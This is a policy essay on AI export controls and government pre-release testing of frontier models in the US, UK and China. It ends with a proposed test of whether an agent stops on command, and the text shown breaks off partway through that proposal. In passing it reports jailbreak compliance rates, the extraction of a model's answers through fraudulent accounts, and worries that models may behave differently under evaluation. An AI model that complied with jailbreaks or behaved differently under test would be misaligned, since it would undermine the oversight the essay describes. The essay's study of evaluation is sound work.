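The government eased its order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

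On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos returned more slowly because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have it. DW reports that Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and deal with them.

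Anthropic also publicly promised the US government expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work with the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, so the dispute deepened an existing relationship. But it made these promises while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best product, so they are hard to call wholly voluntary.

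No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global (2026)). The government could therefore send another letter on the same legal theory, and a developer planning a foreign test would have little warning.

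The rule that BIS issued in November did not settle the question. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. BIS announced it as a rule about chips and servers, not about people querying an AI model. But it narrows the old view that cloud computing lies outside export control, and officials might cite it as a step towards controlling access to models as well.

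### A request to keep models from Britain

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released upgraded versions of both models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to widen the group. UK AISI did not get the model.

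Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

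The first reason has some merit. A model that finds software flaws quickly is more dangerous while those flaws are unfixed, and each extra user adds some risk of a leak. But British testers could have found weaknesses in the model's safeguards, which would have helped both countries. The official added that this was American policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy must have been looser before June, when Anthropic worked with UK AISI and the US government in the same weeks before Fable's launch.

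The White House request differed from the June order in legal force. No licence requirement for Mythos 5.1 is publicly known, so Anthropic could apparently have given the model to UK AISI without breaking the law. Politico said the company had gone along with the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment, and its reasons for withholding the model are not public.

Still, a developer would have found it hard to treat the request as optional. By its own account, the administration first asked Anthropic to pause its June release, then sent the licence order when Anthropic did not. A company with that experience might expect another letter if it refused again. A request also helps the government because it is harder to challenge in court than an order. A customer could challenge the June letter, but a judge would have had little to review in September, when the government had only asked two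 companies to wait. UK AISI could not have sued for access either, because developers let it test their models voluntarily.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had already reversed its request and that developers could again give the British government early access. Reuters received no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The administration published neither the request nor its reversal, so developers have no text setting out which foreign governments they may work with or how long the permission lasts.

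### What Chinese law forbids

A Chinese developer that wanted to show an unreleased model to CAISI would have to consider at least four sets of rules, none of which was written with AI safety tests in mind.

| Chinese rules | Plainly forbidden | Possible with approval | Unclear for an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets law | Sending classified material abroad without permission | Sharing some classified material in official cooperation | Whether officials would classify its abilities or training methods |
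| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without permission | Giving that body the same data | Whether CAISI is a law-enforcement body |
| Technology-export rules and the Export Control Law | Exporting technology on the prohibited list | Exporting technology on the restricted list, or other controlled items | Whether the lists cover a large language model, and whether remote use transfers any technology |
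| Counter-Espionage Law | Illegally giving foreigners state secrets, intelligence or other material related to national security | No separate procedure for sharing information | Whether test results on hacking or weapons are such material |

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information about science and technology. A private company's work for the armed forces or a ministry might become a state secret, but a model does not become one just because it is valuable. The secrecy authorities decide when the status of information is unclear. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, an employee who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases.

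Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data to foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies without government permission. It applies to data on any subject, and the law defines data broadly enough to include model weights and saved answers. A company that breaks the article with serious consequences can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence. CAISI tests models and has no power to punish anyone, so the developer could argue that the article does not apply to sharing with CAISI. A cautious lawyer would point out that CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which investigates breaches of export controls and could use what CAISI learned against the developer.

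Other data rules could apply even if Article 36 does not. A company needs a security assessment by China's internet regulator before it sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, it has had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have notified it or publicly designated the data as important. Separate rules cover training data or chat logs that contain personal information. A developer could avoid most of these problems by limiting the evaluator to querying the model.

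China's export rules classify technology as prohibited, restricted or free to export. A company that wants to export restricted technology must apply to the commerce authorities twice, first for permission to begin substantive negotiations and then, after signing a contract, for an export licence. If an access agreement needed this licence, the developer would have to tell officials about the test before the two sides had settled its terms.

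Since 2020 the restricted list has included some AI technologies, such as speech recognition, "interactive understanding" and personalised recommendations. "Interactive understanding" might cover large language models, since they understand and answer their users, although the rest of that entry deals mostly with voice technology. The Export Control Law goes further by also covering cases where a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual, much like the American deemed-export rule. Neither law settles whether an evaluator who only queries a model receives any technology. Chinese developers therefore face the same basic question as American ones, but have no published advice like that of BIS to rely on.

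The Chinese government can also change the list to stop a particular deal. It added recommendation technology in August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok. ByteDance then said it would follow the new rules, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with the rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. Both cases involved the sale of a business, which transfers far more than a two-week test, but they suggest that officials would expect a developer to ask first.

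The Counter-Espionage Law is the least predictable of the four. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered documents, data and other material "related to national security or interests", a phrase it does not define. A report that a Chinese model can plan a cyberattack might well qualify. The law punishes illegal sharing, so a developer with written approval should be fairly safe. One that had merely found no rule against the test would be taking a real risk, and so would an American evaluator who travelled to Beijing to collect the results.

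The same law also lets China's state security authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. A developer with permission to share a model could therefore still be unable to send engineers abroad to explain it.

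These laws have not stopped Alibaba and DeepSeek from publishing the weights of powerful models, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models without needing the company's help. In the United States, published software also generally falls outside the export regulations. So in both countries, publishing a model's weights may be legally safer for a developer than letting one foreign agency query the model a week before release.

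Official consent can remove most of the Chinese obstacles, as it did for the American audit inspectors in 2022. Chinese officials took part in the handover, so the accounting firms did not have to work out how each secrecy rule applied to each page.

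## Why has no American or Chinese developer offered early access to the other side's evaluators?

As of early December 2026, no American developer is publicly known to have offered Chinese government evaluators access to an unreleased model, nor any Chinese developer to have offered it to CAISI. A developer may have made such an offer privately. METR's staff use codenames even for routine tests, and a company that had approached a rival government would have far more reason for secrecy. An American developer could expect a summons from Congress, and a Chinese one could face charges for describing its model to unauthorized people. A completed test would be harder to conceal than an offer, because several people would have to run it and at least one government would probably want to use the results.

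### The request in Singapore

At a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic refused. That month Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations that were using it to secure their own software, so most American companies didn't have access either.

The request came from a think tank, not formally from the Chinese government, and it did not propose a safety test. A think tank could not have waived China's immunity or promised that Chinese ministries would keep the results to themselves. Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a Chinese state institute that proposed a narrow test on written terms.

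By August, officials in Beijing were worried about the hacking abilities of American models, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Stan (2026), in *China champions open AI to the world*, writes that they feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. A test would have shown them both how dangerous the model was and how to use it, so Anthropic could not easily treat a request for access as harmless.

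### What CAISI has tested without asking

CAISI has published at least five sets of results on Chinese models, all of them after the developer had released the model.

| Model | Released | CAISI published results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | One to eight months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
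| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a month at most |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, jointly with UK AISI | 7 days |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It sent no questions to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not watch the test, block it or substitute a more cautious version. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips in much the same way (CAISI, 2026).

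No company could restrict what CAISI published, as with METR's tests of open-weight models. CAISI could also have retrained GLM-5.2 to remove its refusals, but chose to leave its built-in safeguards in place. For the strongest American models, CAISI depended on the developers, because it measured the models' abilities on versions that have the outer filters switched off and are not available to the public.

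CAISI's independence also affected its estimate of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months, while CAISI put it at about eight. DeepSeek had picked the tests it reported, whereas CAISI had committed to its list in advance and included some tests that no developer could have trained on.

Kimi K3 comes closest to an exception. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot put the model on sale and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI had earlier planned to wait for the weights, according to a statement quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The two agencies said they ran only a few tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but did not explain how they accessed the model. They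 may have used it as ordinary customers, or Moonshot may have helped. If Moonshot did help, this would be the first known case of a Chinese developer cooperating with American government evaluators on a test. It still wouldn't be pre-deployment access, because paying customers already had the model. Moonshot has since released the weights.

Some Americans want to shorten the gap further without asking for earlier access. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, carries a translation of the report.

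Open weights make a foreign test easier to arrange after release, but the test is more useful before release, while the developer can still change the model. Even a 72-hour assessment would come too late once the weights are public. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, the model never refused. Had Z.ai learned this a month before launch, it could have trained the model to refuse some of these tasks. By July, thousands of people could have downloaded copies that Z.ai could not correct.

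Open weights also come without the training data, internal test results and earlier checkpoints that an evaluator would want. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If that is right, CAISI would learn more from Z.ai's engineers than from the downloaded weights.

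### Early testing by the developer's own government

Chinese developers already submit to tests at home before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with political content, and calls for testing the model with at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Local officials then question the model before passing the file to Beijing. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

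This is pre-deployment access, but officials use it largely to control what a chatbot tells the public. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who studies AI governance, says China's rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", as quoted in ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations from Chinese.

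China also has a voluntary programme, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry. CAICT invited companies to register models for a round of tests in June and July 2026 and offered them certificates. In July 2025 it had rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), judging two high-risk and nine medium-risk. It kept most of the detailed results anonymous, which probably makes companies more willing to take part. CAISI offers Chinese developers no similar anonymity.

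The American programme is voluntary and covers only closed models. Under the framework that officials showed to companies in August 2026, the government gets 30 days with a model before release and keeps it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face this review, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models from govt* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Open-weight models from American companies are also exempt. Officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

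The framework would have been poorly suited to reaching Chinese developers in any case. Companies join to stay on good terms with the government, a person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and "China doesn't care about that." Chinese developers may therefore make no offer to CAISI partly because the US government has not set up a procedure for receiving one.

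### Two rivals in the same city

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Either could sue the other in a California court under the same contract and trade-secret law, and collect damages from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If being able to sue were enough to make an access agreement work, the two companies should find it easy to test each other's unreleased models.

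In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the underlying model behaved. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

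Neither company had to publish these useful findings, but every model was already on sale. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. It could enforce its terms without going to court by switching off the service.

The companies failed to agree on a second round in 2026, even though they shared a court system, the first round had led to no known leak, and no export rules stood in the way. Competition law may have made their lawyers cautious, since regulators dislike rivals sharing plans for unreleased products. The more likely obstacle is that each company would have had to show its next product to the rival best able to copy it.

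### Six pairs compared

The table compares these cases with the two that have not happened. The column on rivals shows whether the evaluator, or someone it serves, could profit by using the developer's secrets in a competing model.

| Developer and evaluator | Usable court remedy | Home government's position | Gain for the developer | Could the evaluator help a rival? | Agreed evaluator | Access before release |
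|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer and US government | Limited, but officials face prison for leaks | Asks for the test | Goodwill and federal business | Unlikely | CAISI | Yes, voluntary |
| Chinese developer and Chinese government | Little practical use against a regulator | Requires the test | Permission to launch | Possibly, since the state supports several developers | Internet regulator | Yes, compulsory for many public services |
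| American developer and British government | Possible in British courts | Normally allows it | Expert testing and goodwill | Unlikely | UK AISI | Yes, with interruptions |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong | No special permission needed | Expert testing and publicity | Yes, directly | Each other's safety staff | No, released models only |
| American developer and Chinese government | Weak | No known permission, and perhaps a licence needed | Very little | Yes | None | None known |
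| Chinese developer and US government | Weak | No known permission | Very little | Yes | CAISI exists, but without an agreement | None known |

Six pairs cannot prove a cause, especially since some involve the same companies, but they can count against an explanation that predicts access where there was none, or no access where there was some.

### Courts and permission

The lack of an enforceable remedy does not explain the pattern well. OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong remedy but did not share their unreleased models with each other, while American developers have given the British government access to theirs without much legal protection. The US and British institutes carried out joint pre-deployment tests, including one of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the memoranda of understanding that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding.

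Britain is an imperfect comparison because a developer with a binding contract could sue the government in London and expect judges to apply the contract fairly. A developer that trusts a country's courts may also need them less, because officials there are less likely to cheat. An American company could not expect the same of courts or officials in Beijing. A legal remedy might therefore still matter to a developer that was otherwise ready to offer access, but there is no sign that any American or Chinese developer has reached that point.

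The lack of government permission is a better-supported explanation. Developers stopped sharing new models with UK AISI when the White House asked them to in September 2026. Only Washington's position had changed, while the courts, the evaluator and the developers' commercial interests were the same as before. A developer that complied with that request about Britain would be very unlikely to defy a similar one about China.

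The need for government permission does not fully explain the lack of offers either. Before June 2026, under BIS's advice on cloud software, an American developer could probably have let a civilian Chinese institute query an unreleased model without a licence if the institute was not on a restricted list, but no developer is known to have tried.

Developers had also publicly said they would follow their governments' lead. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the commitments, signatories should consider evaluations by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". That wording would allow Z.ai to show a model to CAISI if Beijing approved, or OpenAI to show one to a Chinese institute if Washington approved. Neither government is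 known to have named such a body in the other country.

### What would a developer gain?

American developers sell very little in China, mostly by choice. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access there. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. It cited national security, and one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

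This makes it hard to treat the lack of a market as a separate cause. Microsoft opened its source code to keep a customer, but Anthropic turned paying customers away, so a better commercial offer from China might not have changed its mind. A safety test would also not be enough to let an American chatbot into the Chinese market, since it would still have to register with the internet regulator and follow rules on political content.

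Chinese developers, by contrast, already have American users. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. CAISI's approval might reassure a bank or a hospital, but thousands of other customers use the models without it.

That could change if Washington threatened Chinese developers' access to the American market. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using the Entity List. If hosts became liable, they would want proof that a model was safe, and an early CAISI test could supply it. China admitted American audit inspectors in 2022 after a similar threat to its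 companies' American listings. If the same pressure works here, Chinese developers should start to take an interest in CAISI if such a rule appears, but not otherwise.

American companies already face a mild version of this pressure at home. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that a developer's relationship with the Commerce Department is becoming a signal of its long-term prospects as a supplier to businesses. The outlet is minor and quotes an unnamed analyst, but the logic is sound, because a bank with federal contracts would prefer a supplier that federal testers know.

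### Open weights

Open weights partly explain why Chinese developers have not offered early access, but they don't explain why American developers haven't. CAISI had no need to ask DeepSeek for a model that it could download. Chinese developers also have their own reasons to publish weights. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst argues that American chip controls leave these developers short of computing power, so a company like Moonshot gains influence by letting others run its models.

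The publication of model weights gives CAISI less reason to ask for early access, but it explains less well why Chinese developers haven't offered it. ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025. CAISI couldn't download these models, yet neither company is known to have offered early access.

Chinese evaluators have less access than American ones, because the leading American models are closed and their developers restrict access in China. Chinese evaluators can study American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has included American models in its published risk tests. But they cannot download Mythos. If open weights removed the need for early access, American developers should receive more requests for it than Chinese developers. The Singapore request fits that prediction,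 though it is only one case.

### Would the evaluator pass on what it learned?

An American developer has a specific reason to fear that a Chinese evaluator's findings would reach hackers. Since 2021, companies that make network products for sale in China have had to report any security flaw they find to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a flaw under the rule, but a state evaluator might pass one on without being told to.

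A Chinese developer could make nearly the same argument about Washington. Under a policy published in 2017, US agencies decide case by case whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. CAISI built some of its private tests with other federal agencies, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. NIST also lists "the state of international AI competition" among the subjects CAISI must assess. A Chinese company would reasonably assume that what it showed CAISI might soon interest other US officials.

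All of this concerns what the two governments could do with an evaluator's findings, and is not evidence that an evaluator has ever passed any on.

A more immediate dispute is over copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House announced measures against such extraction, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. The US government has described the efforts as "aggressive, malicious". According to ABC News, China responds that Washington wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

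Even if every accusation is true, a short test would add little to what the companies already have. An evaluator limited to 10,000 queries a day for ten working days would collect 100,000 answers, or about 0.6% of what Anthropic says the three companies took. But query limits would not prevent an evaluator from getting a single valuable answer, such as a working attack.

The accusations matter more for trust. If Anthropic believes that Chinese companies are already stealing from it, it will expect a Chinese state institute to do the same. A disputed report of China-linked access to Mythos probably strengthened that suspicion. Such unauthorised access, if it happened, would reveal a gap in Anthropic's security but would be weak evidence about whether a named Chinese evaluator would keep a contract.

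This explanation best accounts for OpenAI and Anthropic. Apart from the compulsory Chinese tests, every developer in the table that shared an unreleased model shared it with an evaluator that had no competing model to help. METR and Apollo Research also fit this pattern. It is consistent with the earlier condition for a self-enforcing agreement, because a competitor has more to gain by cheating.

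### Whom would an American developer call?

A Chinese developer that wanted to approach the US government would know to start with CAISI, whose job includes dealing with industry. An American developer would have several choices in China and no guidance on which to approach. The internet regulator registers chatbots but mostly checks content. CAICT runs voluntary tests and works closely with Chinese industry, which includes the American developer's competitors. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill but builds its own models. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, and the US government has not publicly accepted it as CAISI's counterpart.

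A developer cannot draft a sensible agreement until it knows who will sign, whose staff will see the model, and which ministry can order those staff to disclose what they saw. The lack of a Chinese counterpart is therefore a real obstacle for American companies, but it cannot explain why Chinese developers have not approached CAISI. It is also among the easiest obstacles to remove, since Beijing could quickly name an institute. The obstacle remains, which suggests that neither government has wanted an arrangement enough to do the administrative work.

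### Hostility and Beijing's complaints

CAISI's publications on Chinese models give Chinese developers little reason to cooperate. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

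A developer would want to hear about a result like the jailbreak finding privately before launch. But DeepSeek could hardly expect a private warning from an agency whose minister used the results to advertise American products. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking was calmer but again included censorship results. The censorship is real, and an evaluator has every right to publish unwelcome facts, but a company has little reason to offer early access if it expects only earlier bad publicity in return.

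American developers have been just as frank about the rivalry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the United States should slow China's progress by keeping its controls on advanced chips, although he added that slowing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reports. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that month that advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he personally did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

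Beijing's most concrete complaint is about unequal rules. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, said that before the coming talks between the two governments, the United States would first have to prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The account also called on both sides to agree on where "genuine security threats" end and mere competition begins. It often signals official thinking but does not speak for a ministry, so this was not a formal Chinese position.

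The complaint has some substance. A Chinese company must register a public chatbot before launch, while an American one can decline federal review. CAISI also publishes tests of Chinese models, but China cannot test closed American models in the same way because it cannot download them. But the demand for equal audits would be more convincing if China required regular red-teaming of its most advanced models or published its results with names attached. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt from the American pre-release review, so in that respect they face a lighter process in the United States than closed American models do.

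Hostility between the two governments fits the record on both sides, but it seems to block access mainly when the visitor could use what it sees against the host and the host gets little in return. The governments were also on bad terms when American inspectors opened Chinese audit files in Hong Kong. Each had something to gain from that deal, though, and the officials wanted evidence about past accounts, which could not help anyone build a better product.

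The table cannot show how much each of those conditions contributes, because in both of its US–China rows the home government has given no known permission, the evaluator could help a rival, and the developer would gain almost nothing. The conditions also reinforce one another. A government that fears its rival withholds permission, a company that shares the fear gives up the market, and officials then have no reason to name a counterpart. Nothing has yet happened that would separate their effects. If Washington licensed a test and no developer volunteered, permission could not have been the main obstacle. If a Chinese developer with a closed model won Beijing's approval and CAISI turned it down, the problem would lie with the American government.

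## What would a first US–China access arrangement need?

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but not about showing each other models. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

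On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports.

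Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither account mentions access to models, and the governments are not publicly known to have held a separate session of the dialogue since. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

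The new channel would let Washington warn Beijing if an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's servers, but it would not give Chinese scientists access to query the model. The warning system is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) points out that earlier hotlines have a patchy record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. Lim and Kok also note that the plan leaves out private companies, which own the models.

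In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would tell each government how the other tests its models, but not the results.

### Proposals that stop short of access

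Several researchers think the two countries should start by exchanging methods. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each country would reduce the risks of its own models out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan argues that each country gains when the other gets better at testing, because an AI disaster in one could spill into the other.

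The plan does not require trust. American officials could not rely on a Chinese official's claim to take a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a technical conversation often shows whether the other side has worked on the problem. Sheehan also rejects trading safety measures for looser American chip controls, because a government that tests models only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Access would probably suffer in the same way, since a developer whose government had traded access to its model for looser chip controls would have reason to show as little as possible.

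Beyond talks, CAISI and a Chinese institute could run the same test on the same two open-weight models, one from each country, and compare the results. They wouldn't need anyone's permission. If the results differed widely, at least one institute would have set up the test badly, and both would want to know that before relying on each other's figures for a closed model.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint work. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national-security secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may suit rivals best. Tests of a model's knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons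 are among those governments most want, but they are harder to share because they draw on sensitive information themselves.

One of their historical examples suggests what a good first subject looks like. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each country was safer if the other had them, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked.

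In a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discuss three complementary ways to check a claim about AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An access agreement could combine all three. For example, officials might watch a test while a cryptographic record showed that nobody had altered the results and the data centre's hardware confirmed which model had run. Shih and colleagues warn that some of the methods are more mature than others and that any practical arrangement needs more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

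*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes excluding access to American models from the talks entirely and limiting them to a modest exchange of technical practices. That caution makes sense for unreleased models. It is less convincing for a model that customers in much of the world can already use, so the arrangement below begins with such a model.

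### A modest test, step by step

Suppose a Chinese state institute wants to test a closed American model, and CAISI wants to test a closed Chinese one on the same terms. Each wants to know whether the other country's model, working as an agent, stops when the person in charge tells it to. The leaders of both countries have publicly supported human control of AI, and the answer would not help anyone build a weapon. Lena works for the Chinese institute.

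1. The developer offers a model that is already on sale. Its name, launch date and general abilities are public, so the two sides can do without most of what an NDA protects before a launch. The test would still give Lena something new, because leading American developers restrict access in China.

2. The two sides agree in writing on the tasks. The model does routine office work, and partway through each job someone tells it to stop. Before Lena hands over her 400 tasks, the developer gives the host a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to a version it has not retrained to pass them. In a domestic test, a contract would limit what Lena could use the model for, and a judge could enforce the limit. Here, software rejects any task that is not on the list.

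3. A government institute in a third country, say Singapore, provides the room, the computers and the logs. Lena leaves her phone and notebook outside, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The host supplies the security that an evaluator like METR maintains in its own office, where a developer can hold it to a contract. It also repeats 40 of the tasks through an ordinary customer account. A large difference in the results would suggest that the developer had shown Lena a better-behaved model than the one it sells.

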